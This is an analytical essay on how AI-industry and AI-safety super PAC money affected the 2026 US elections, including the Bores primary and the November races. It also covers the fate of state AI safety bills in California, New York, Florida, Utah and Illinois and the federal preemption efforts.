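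Suppose ten state legislators plan to introduce AI safety bills, but four give up after a super PAC attacks a sponsor in another state. The other six introduce their bills, and three pass. A researcher who studied only those six bills might find no connection between money and votes. The sponsors who went ahead would also tend to hold the safest seats, so they would seem unworried by outside spending. The data would leave out the four bills that were never introduced, and their loss might have been the largest effect of the money.

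Comparisons between states come closest to solving this problem, because researchers can measure a tax rate whether or not anyone proposed to change it. The same method will not work for AI, because every state has had to allow independent corporate spending since 2010, before any of them considered an AI safety law. That leaves no group of states without such spending for comparison.

Draft bills would be better evidence, but legislatures usually keep requests to their drafting offices confidential. Researchers could interview staff, though staff may not want to admit that their boss was afraid. They could also check whether sponsors of safety bills were less likely to reintroduce them in the next session after a prominent attack or in districts with competitive primaries. This would still miss a legislator who had never sponsored a safety bill and, after reading about the Bores campaign,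 decided to work on something else.

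## Election results in 2026 and what they can show

The two candidates who received the most support from the AI networks in 2026, Alex Bores in New York and Darline Graham in South Carolina, both lost. Most of the other candidates the networks backed won, but usually in safe seats. Democrats also did so well in November that a candidate's party predicted the outcome of close races better than the networks' support did. The results therefore show little about whether the ads moved voters.

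### The Manhattan primary

Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, was running to replace Representative Jerry Nadler in the state's 12th congressional district. The Leading the Future network spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First's network spent $13 million to $15 million for him, depending on the tracker. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts total spending by groups that favor safety rules at $19 million. All outside groups together spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

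On June 23, Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety too, so the seat was going to a supporter of AI regulation whichever of the top two won. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." (As far as the filings show, neither company's own money paid for the ads.)

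When Axios asked Leading the Future about the result, its co-founder Josh Vlasto claimed no credit. He said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI took this as a sign that the network knew it had not beaten Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Bot Mutiny reports that Bores later said the ads had drawn more attention to AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks had failed, because Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat and Public First had not elected a champion of it.

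Calvin's explanation leaves out his own side's money. Suppose, for illustration, that Bores lost by 4,000 votes and that every $1,000 of advertising moved one vote. That price is well above Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's estimates for general elections, to allow for viewers outside the district. Leading the Future's $8.2 million would then have lost Bores 8,200 votes, and Public First's $15 million would have won him 15,000.

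| Who spends | Bores's margin in votes |
|---|---|
| Both networks, as happened | −4,000 |
| Only Public First | +4,200 |
| Only Leading the Future | −19,000 |
| Neither | −10,800 |

On these numbers, Bores would have won if Leading the Future had not attacked him. But Public First would probably not have spent $15 million on an assemblyman whom nobody had attacked. If neither network had spent, which is the more realistic alternative, he would have lost by more. So Leading the Future may well have helped Bores by attacking him, as Calvin says, but mainly because the attack brought in his allies' money. This assumes that the two sides' ads were about equally effective. If a dollar of attack ads had 1.8 times the effect of a dollar of supporting ads, the two campaigns would have canceled out.

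Other factors may also have affected the race. Lasher entered the primary as the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him. Bores's rise in the polls may also be partly due to ordinary campaigning, since Leading the Future named him as a target seven months before the vote, when few people were paying attention.

Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of Molly White's tracker, has a "Goal achieved?" label, which usually means that a candidate the industry supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future achieved its goal in the Manhattan race, although the winner supports AI regulation too.

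### Other primaries

In March, the AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on the Illinois Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). Most of the losses were crypto's. Its super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination, and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, who won a House nomination (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The Illinois results are therefore better evidence about crypto's attack ads than about AI's.

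In Texas, Chris Gober won his Republican nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) wrote that American Mission's ad helped him, which is plausible, but his winning after the ad ran is weak evidence that the ad caused the win. Public First's Republican committee backed Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, who won their primaries but lost in November, so the network gained no ally in Congress from this spending.

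On election night, White's *Election results* assessed the primary spending of crypto and AI super PACs in 88 seats. The groups had achieved their aim in 80, or 91 percent, missed it in four and had mixed results in four. But only 72 percent of the $133.8 million had gone to the winning side. The percentages differ because the seat count gives a small sum spent on a safe incumbent the same weight as the $23 million fight over Bores.

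Some of the primary money went to candidates who hardly needed it. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that Think Big spent more than $700,000 supporting Dan Koh in a Massachusetts Democratic primary he led by 15 to 20 points. She found that none of the major AI or crypto networks had backed an underdog.

### November

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. The table lists eight general-election races in which at least one AI network had supported or opposed a candidate on the ballot. The vote shares come from Sataua's count on the morning after the election, and the spending figures from her article, the trackers and White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

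| Race | Network's side | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $5.2M | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
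| Florida, 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost, 46.4% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $599,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Texas, 35th District | Public First, for Carlos De La Cruz (R) | $1.5M | Lost |

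Republicans lost seven of the eight races, and which network backed them made no visible difference. In *The AI factions*, a guide for the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) found that the Democrats Public First backed won and the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Republicans also did badly in races where AI super PACs spent nothing. Citation Needed lists Representatives Mike Lawler of New York and Zach Nunn of Iowa, who both lost such races.

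The industry spent more on South Carolina's race than on any other close general election. In the days after the vote, published totals of its spending for Graham ranged from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, and Citation Needed's figure had reached $5.2 million by early December. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the spending and called her "Data Center Darline."

Graham's defeat doesn't show that the ads failed. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw's estimate for Senate races implies that the ads won her about 26,000 votes. If 2 million people voted and those votes came from Andrews, the ads cut her losing margin by 2.6 points, from 7 to 4.4. The gain was probably smaller, because some of the money went to her primary runoff. Andrews's attacks may also have turned the spending into a liability, but nobody seems to have measured how many votes they moved.

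Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts their spending at $50.7 million in primaries and $8.5 million in general elections. Five percent of the combined sum is about $3 million, so roughly two-thirds of the general-election money went to races that were not close. Late purchases in South Carolina may have raised the contested share a little.

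White's finding that 72 percent of crypto and AI money went to competitive races doesn't contradict Sledge's. Her figure includes primaries and the $64 million that crypto groups spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

In the same Intercept discussion, Sledge suggested that the network may back safe candidates to gain "a few friends in Congress," since a handful of members can sometimes stop a bill. If so, the spending achieved its purpose when those candidates won, even though they would have won without it.

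Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which both attack candidates they see as too close to the AI industry, with defeating all 11 of their general-election targets. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so there were ten different targets. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the national swing toward Democrats. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so that swing can't explain his loss. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, spent about $2 million on Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost.

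Voters went against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage, who also cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In an earlier survey by Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, as Rogelberg reported. AI may have become more important to voters since then, but the questions also differ. People readily agree that a subject matters when a pollster asks about it alone, while a ranking forces them to weigh it against issues such as the cost of living. Neither poll distinguishes concern about safety testing from concern about electricity bills.

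### What observers and the networks concluded

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, so he was judging the primaries and the public mood, not the November results. The remark was still notable because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

After the election, WIRED concluded that the network had little effect on the midterms. It reported that, according to Stan, Leading the Future had spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

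In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for Transformer, Hashim (2026) went further. He argued that AI had not decided many people's votes, but that the industry's super PACs had failed, the safety super PACs had won major victories, and members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry. The claim about the safety groups fits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance much better than Public First. At least $18.3 million of the $26.4 million that Public First's network spent went to Bores, De La Cruz, Marques and Singer, none of whom will be in Congress. For Leading the Future, the industry's network, the three losing Republicans in the table account for $6.3 million of $37.6 million. Leading the Future therefore did better by dollars. Even if its $8.2 million against Bores also counts as a failure, 39 percent of its spending was unsuccessful, compared with at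 least 69 percent for Public First.

People also disagree about Leading the Future's record in close races. Hashim writes that South Carolina was the only competitive race it spent money on, which makes its record no wins and one loss. Gage counts three losses by adding Montana and North Carolina. Sataua includes Moskowitz's race among the most competitive, which adds a win. All three views are defensible, because the record depends on whose race ratings one uses and on whether money spent in a primary counts toward November.

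Hashim's prediction about fear fits members' incentives, and crypto's results also support it. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat did the most to make lawmakers fear Fairshake, won a Senate seat in Ohio even though crypto groups spent $64 million against him. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from that fear and that lawmakers now have less reason for it. But a legislator might also notice that Brown needed a Democratic landslide to return to the Senate.

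Neither AI network conceded anything. According to Gage, Leading the Future said it was committed to working over several elections and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might," and his group called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

### Why a win rate measures little

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake told an industry newsletter that the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

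An invented example shows how easily a group can get a high win rate. Suppose it backs ten candidates, nine in safe seats where each has a 95 percent chance of winning and one in a toss-up, and its money has no effect on anyone. It should expect

9 × 0.95 + 1 × 0.5 = 9.05 wins

That is a success rate of about 90 percent. The group has a 78 percent chance of winning at least nine of the ten races and a 32 percent chance of winning all ten.

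Now suppose the money raises the chance of winning the toss-up from 50 to 60 percent. The expected win rate rises by one percentage point, from 90.5 to 91.5 percent, which is too small to detect because luck alone typically moves the rate by about eight points. A second group that backs ten candidates in toss-ups and has the same effect on each would expect to win only 60 percent of its races. It would look much less successful than the first group, although its money had added ten times as many expected wins.

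Leaving out the safe seats helps, but there are too few close races to learn much from wins and losses. Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, and chance alone would give it nine, plus or minus two. A researcher would need about 190 toss-ups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the win rate from 50 to 60 percent, but crypto and AI groups together spent money in only 44 competitive contests in 2026, including primaries.

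Wave elections make a group's win record even harder to interpret because the outcomes of close races are not independent. When the whole country moves 4 points toward one party, that party wins most of the close races. A group that backed mostly Republicans in 2026 would have had a bad record no matter how good its ads were.

### A better test

Vote shares contain more information than wins. A researcher could ask how far each candidate finished above or below a forecast made before the money arrived, and then compare candidates who got money with similar candidates who didn't:

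effect = (S₁ − F₁) − (S₀ − F₀)

Here S is the average share of the vote and F is the average forecast, with 1 marking candidates who got money and 0 marking those who did not. Suppose forecasters expected both groups of Republicans to get 49 percent, but those with AI money got 46.5 percent and those without it got 45.5. The effect is −2.5 − (−3.5), or 1 point in favor of the ads, even if all the supported candidates lost.

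This test needs forecasts made before the spending. Citation Needed uses race ratings that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan election forecaster, published on October 20 and 23. The networks had made most of their purchases by then, so if the ads had worked, the ratings would already reflect some of the gain. The ratings are fine for sorting races into safe and close, but using them in this test would understate any effect of the ads.

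A group's choice of candidates is a harder problem. Networks have private polls and may pick candidates who are already gaining support and would beat the public forecasts without any help. Comparing neighboring counties in different television markets, as Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw did, reduces this problem. A network could remove it by listing 20 similar races and choosing at random which ten to enter. It would learn more about its ads than it can from any scorecard, but few donors would agree to stay out of ten useful races chosen at random.

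The effect of spending is hardest to test in primaries, because forecasts are scarce and each field of candidates is different. The most natural comparison for Bores is Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote a 2024 AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Leading the Future's super PACs reported spending nothing against Wiener, and he won a House seat in San Francisco with Public First's support. Bores, who also wrote a safety bill, lost to Lasher after an $8 million attack. But Bores might have lost without the attack, and Wiener might have won despite a similar one.

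## What happened to AI safety bills while the money was being spent

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, no state had a safety law aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. By July 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had one, so the network did not stop them. But it may have helped weaken them. New York's governor proposed cutting the strongest duties from her state's bill the same week the network began running ads against the bill's author. However, technology companies were also lobbying her, California had just settled on a milder law, and President Trump was about to order federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

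| Date | Money | Legislation |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; the US Senate removes a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill |
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Leading the Future launches and takes in $50M from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | California weakens SB 53, then enacts it |
| Oct.–Nov. 2025 | Build American AI prepares an ad campaign; the network names Alex Bores as a target | The RAISE Act awaits the governor's decision |
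| Dec. 2025 | Think Big runs its first ad against Bores | Governor Hochul proposes a rewrite (Dec. 9); Trump signs an order against state AI laws (Dec. 11); Hochul signs the RAISE Act (Dec. 19) |
| Feb.–Mar. 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz give another $25M; AI groups spend in the Illinois and Texas primaries | Utah's bill fails; Florida's House ignores a Senate bill; New York enacts the weaker RAISE text |
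| Apr.–July 2026 | The network endorses Florida's House speaker; both networks fight over Bores | Florida's House refuses again; House members draft a preemption bill; Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| Sept. 2026 | Both networks prepare for November | Senators draft a stricter preemption bill |

Campaign Legal Center notes that large companies spend especially heavily when policymakers are about to make major decisions, so spending would tend to coincide with major bills even if it had no effect on them. Dates can rule out an explanation, for example when a payment came after the decision it supposedly bought, but they can't prove that a payment influenced a decision.

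### California before and after the super PACs

California's first attempt failed before either AI network existed. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

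Eleven months before Leading the Future launched, the industry helped defeat the strictest bill of its kind by lobbying a governor who had doubts of his own. A later bill losing its strictest duties is therefore not, by itself, evidence of super PAC influence. That defeat is an imperfect baseline for lobbying without super PACs, because Fairshake had spent heavily against Katie Porter in California earlier that year.

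Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, relied on transparency. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more disclosure by developers. The bill requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not bar them from releasing a dangerous model. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

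Legislators weakened SB 53 in the weeks before they passed it. San Francisco Public Press reports that they narrowed the duty to report incidents to mainly cover events that had already killed or injured people or caused enormous losses. Reports that had been meant to give early warning would now mostly document disasters after they happened. In the same period, Leading the Future launched and Meta announced that it would fund a super PAC in California, which gave legislators a new reason to be careful. But the lobbying campaign that San Francisco Public Press describes had begun in mid-2025, before either announcement, so ordinary lobbying explains the change at least as well as fear of attack ads does.

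### What New York removed from the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes, was closer to the bill that Newsom had vetoed. The state Senate passed it on June 12, 2025 (Gounardes, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that industry groups had lobbied against it without success, including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs.

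The New York State Senate bill *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. It required them to publish a safety plan, put safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It barred them from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through crimes that a model committed without meaningful human involvement.

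A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes. These "chapter amendments" can be technical or substantial, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, had until the end of 2025 to decide on the RAISE Act. On December 9 she proposed replacing its entire text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. Dayen, of The American Prospect, and Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, first reported the plan.

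| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, Dec. 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100M on computing for training | Frontier developers with revenue over $500M | Frontier developers with revenue over $500M |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours, including some that have hurt nobody | Within 15 days, once harm has occurred | Within 72 hours, mostly once harm has occurred |
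| Cheaper models trained on a large model's output | Covered if computing cost over $5M | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Maximum fine | $10M, then $30M for later violations | $1M | $1M, then $3M for later violations |

The final law changed when a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make the model work and would let thieves run it themselves. The June version gave the developer 72 hours to report a theft that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, a theft counts as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The one kind of event that still counts before any harm occurs is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

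The revenue threshold exempts a well-funded company that has trained a powerful model but sells little. The amended text from the New York State Senate still requires such a company to report incidents, but its main section on fines covers only developers above the threshold. The fines for those developers are also small. A company with $500 million in revenue would risk a fine of 0.2 percent of its revenue for a first violation, compared with 2 percent under the June version.

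Legislators won back part of what Hochul had cut. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits them with restoring the 72-hour deadline, requiring more detailed safety plans and creating an oversight office with broader authority than California's. The final law is also stricter than the June version in defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of 100 or more. Bores and Gounardes described the result as a victory. The Senate passed the amendments 58 to 1 in January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, and Hochul signed them on March 27. They take effect on January 1, 2027.

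### Did the super PAC scare the governor?

Many people had asked Hochul for changes. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, wanted the bill to look more like California's law and held a fundraiser for her that fall. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and gave money to Leading the Future's network, also held one. Dayen reported that the American Innovators Network sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill, and Lapowsky put the group's spending against AI regulation in the state that year at more than $300,000. Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Chamber of Progress, another industry group, asked for a veto.

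Bores, on the other side, also held a fundraiser, which brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Some of Dayen's sources suggested that she left the bill on her desk for months so that she could collect money from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have no effect on government decisions. Hochul gave her own reason when she signed the bill, writing that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

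The claim that fear of Leading the Future changed Hochul's mind rests mainly on an informed guess by one anonymous source, who had seen her proposal and told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The network's first ad against Bores came out the same week as the proposal, probably too late to have caused it. But the network had named Bores as a target in November, and Hochul faced reelection in 2026.

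But ads are a weak threat in a statewide race for governor, because a campaign the size of the one the network later ran against Bores would make up a much smaller share of what New Yorkers see and hear about a sitting governor. Lapowsky's sources also said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. Hochul's office might have wanted a quick and defensible text and copied a law that another large state had just adopted. Tech:NYC praised the result for making the two states' rules similar.

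The rewrite is weak evidence of fear because it was likely anyway. Suppose that, before hearing about it, someone thought there was a 30 percent chance that Hochul feared the network. Suppose also that she would have gutted the bill with a probability of 90 percent if she was afraid and 70 percent if she wasn't, given the lobbying and what had happened in California. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' rule then gives the chance that she was afraid, given the rewrite:

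0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%

The probability rises by only 6 points. Drafts from Hochul's office would be stronger evidence. If her staff wanted California's approach before August 2025, the super PAC probably didn't affect the proposal. If they had planned to accept most of the bill until Leading the Future named Bores, the anonymous source's guess would be much more plausible.

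Trump's order doesn't explain the proposal either, because he signed the order two days after the proposal. He had, however, announced that week that he wanted "One Rulebook" for AI. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), and told the public that Washington didn't care about protecting them from AI.

### Florida and Utah, where bills failed

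Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots and bar state offices from using Chinese AI tools. Its main provisions did not require developers to test for severe dangers, so it was not safety legislation in the strict sense. But it challenged Leading the Future's central demand, that only the federal government should regulate AI.

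The state Senate approved the bill by 35 votes to 2 in March 2026, WUSF (2026) reported, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to take it up. DeSantis tried again in a special session that spring. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously, and Perez blocked it again. Leading the Future had endorsed Perez the week before, according to The Daily Signal's *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*.

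The endorsement can't have caused the first refusal, which came weeks earlier. It may have rewarded Perez for that refusal and encouraged him to repeat it, as a theory of exchange would predict. But he had three other reasons to say no. The White House had contacted him and his staff in February, a source close to the House leadership said he already believed that AI was a federal matter, and the House under Perez was hostile to most of what DeSantis wanted, according to Caputo (2026), in *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’*. Perez also told reporters that the state would have to act if Congress didn't, according to the Miami Herald. The endorsement was probably a result of his position rather than its cause.

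Public pressure did not change his position. DeSantis spent weeks publicly urging lawmakers to act, and the attorney general he had appointed opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after a shooting at Florida State University.

Utah's HB 286 fits the definition of safety legislation better. The version in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of frontier models to publish public safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican.

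On February 12, 2026, the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286*, calling the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and urged him to drop the bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. Days after the memo, House majority leader Casey Snider moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported.

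The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER (2026) asked. Trump's December order had exempted child safety laws from its campaign against state rules, so the White House was opposing a bill that the order partly exempted.

White House pressure explains Utah's outcome far better than campaign money does. The memo is public, it came just before the bill stalled, and a Republican legislature has more to fear from a Republican president than from a super PAC. Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs that spring, but the documented pressure on his bill came from the administration.

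In both states, one leader could stop a bill without a vote by the full House. A group that wants to block legislation may therefore need to influence only one person, no matter how many members support the bill or how safe they feel. Brad Carson of Public First raised the same concern in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, asking whether "people who occupy those choke points" would "get intimidated."

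### Illinois, where a stricter law passed

Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California's and New York's laws are similar but lack this requirement.

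AI-funded committees were spending in Illinois before the vote. Meta's committee, Making Our Tomorrow, spent on state legislative races in the March primaries, and Think Big supported two Democrats for Congress there. The bill's sponsor, state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, also faced a threat from Trump, which she dismissed, according to Fortune (2026).

The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this bill, so legislators had little reason to fear the industry over it. The companies may have supported it partly because the auditors judge a company by its own plan. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that developers meet their own standards. A developer that promises little could therefore pass easily. Still, an auditor makes it harder for a company to promise a lot and do less, and New York's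 final law has no such check.

The Illinois law is evidence against a strong chilling effect. Legislators passed a bill that went further than the California and New York laws two months after AI groups spent money in their primaries, and Pritzker signed it two weeks after Bores lost his primary. It is weaker evidence about a chilling effect on the kind of bill that AI companies dislike most. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a dangerous model, but neither California nor New York enacted that ban.

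The three states with safety laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures, while the Florida and Utah bills failed under Republicans. Leading the Future spent money in both parties, so its spending alone would not explain that split. White House pressure would explain it, because that pressure carries more weight with Republicans, and The Daily Signal reports that White House officials also pressed Missouri and Tennessee over child safety bills. Democratic states may also be more willing to regulate business, and five states are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

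### The campaign for a single federal rule

The worst defeat for preemption came before Leading the Future started. In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules into a budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

In the fall, the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, was preparing a multimillion-dollar issue-ad campaign for federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Within six weeks, supporters of a moratorium had tried and failed to attach one to the annual defense bill, Dayen reported.

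Trump then acted alone, ordering federal agencies on December 11 to challenge state laws that get in the way of what the order called a "minimally burdensome national standard." An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration relied on the threat of lawsuits and on pressure like the Utah memo. In March 2026, the White House released a policy framework asking Congress to preempt state laws, including those that regulate "AI development," according to DWT.

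The network's ads probably did not produce the order. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune reported that it would align itself with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, so Sacks held his view before the network began spending. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., made three months before the order, is a more direct connection to Trump. No public evidence shows that the gift affected his decision, and he had called for a single federal standard that July, before the gift.

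Congress moved toward taking some power from states in exchange for federal duties on developers. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

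By September, Senate negotiators had gone further. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and would let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would still override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. The power to block a release is close to what Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act nine months earlier.

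During the year in which the Leading the Future network spent most of its money, proposals to preempt state AI laws came to include more safety duties. The 2025 proposal would have banned state rules for ten years and imposed no safety duties in return. The 2026 drafts offered audits, and later a power to block models. The simplest explanation is that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats, who had no reason to give up state laws without getting something in return. The money may still have mattered, because without it Congress might have dropped preemption and kept the duties, but the drafts are not enough to tell whether it would have.

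OpenAI was also pursuing similar laws state by state, an approach its top strategist called "reverse federalism," while its president was helping to fund a network that wanted Congress to overrule the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that companies care more about who makes the rules than about what the rules are. Either matching state laws or a federal override would give OpenAI roughly one set of rules. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so matching laws there could set the national standard without Congress. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits the state-by-state strategy.

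By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, but that a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Any bill needs Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has asked for preemption, so Democrats who want binding safety duties may have to offer him some of it.

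### Counting bills and asking legislators

The number of safety laws rose from zero to three in the year after August 2025. Comparing the number of bills introduced before and after the launch would be misleading. State legislatures do most of their work between January and June, so the fall of 2025 would look quiet regardless, and AI attracted far more attention in 2026 than a year earlier. Totals for all AI bills would also mislead, because they mix safety bills with many others. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, some of which aimed to help the industry grow (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

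A useful analysis would compare the growth in safety bills from the 2025 session to the 2026 session with the growth in AI bills that the networks have little reason to fight, such as bans on sexual deepfakes. Suppose safety bills rose from 20 to 30 while deepfake bills doubled from 100 to 200. Had safety bills also doubled, there would have been 40, so the shortfall is 10. Fear of super PACs could explain it, but so could White House pressure or a belief that Congress was about to act.

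Legislators' own statements instead suggest defiance. When Leading the Future made Bores its first target, he told reporters that if its backers were afraid of regulators who understand their business, "they are telling on themselves," according to Common Dreams. Fox News reported that he blamed pressure from big technology companies for Hochul's rewrite, but he did not say the pressure had changed his own position. Gounardes told City & State that legislators had "fought back" while technology investors tried to write their own safety laws. Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he wasn't discouraged and planned to keep working on AI policy in the state Senate.

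None of these sponsors said that fear of a super PAC had made them drop or soften a bill. But they are the ones who went ahead, and Bores and Fiefia were also running for higher office, where defying AI money could win votes.

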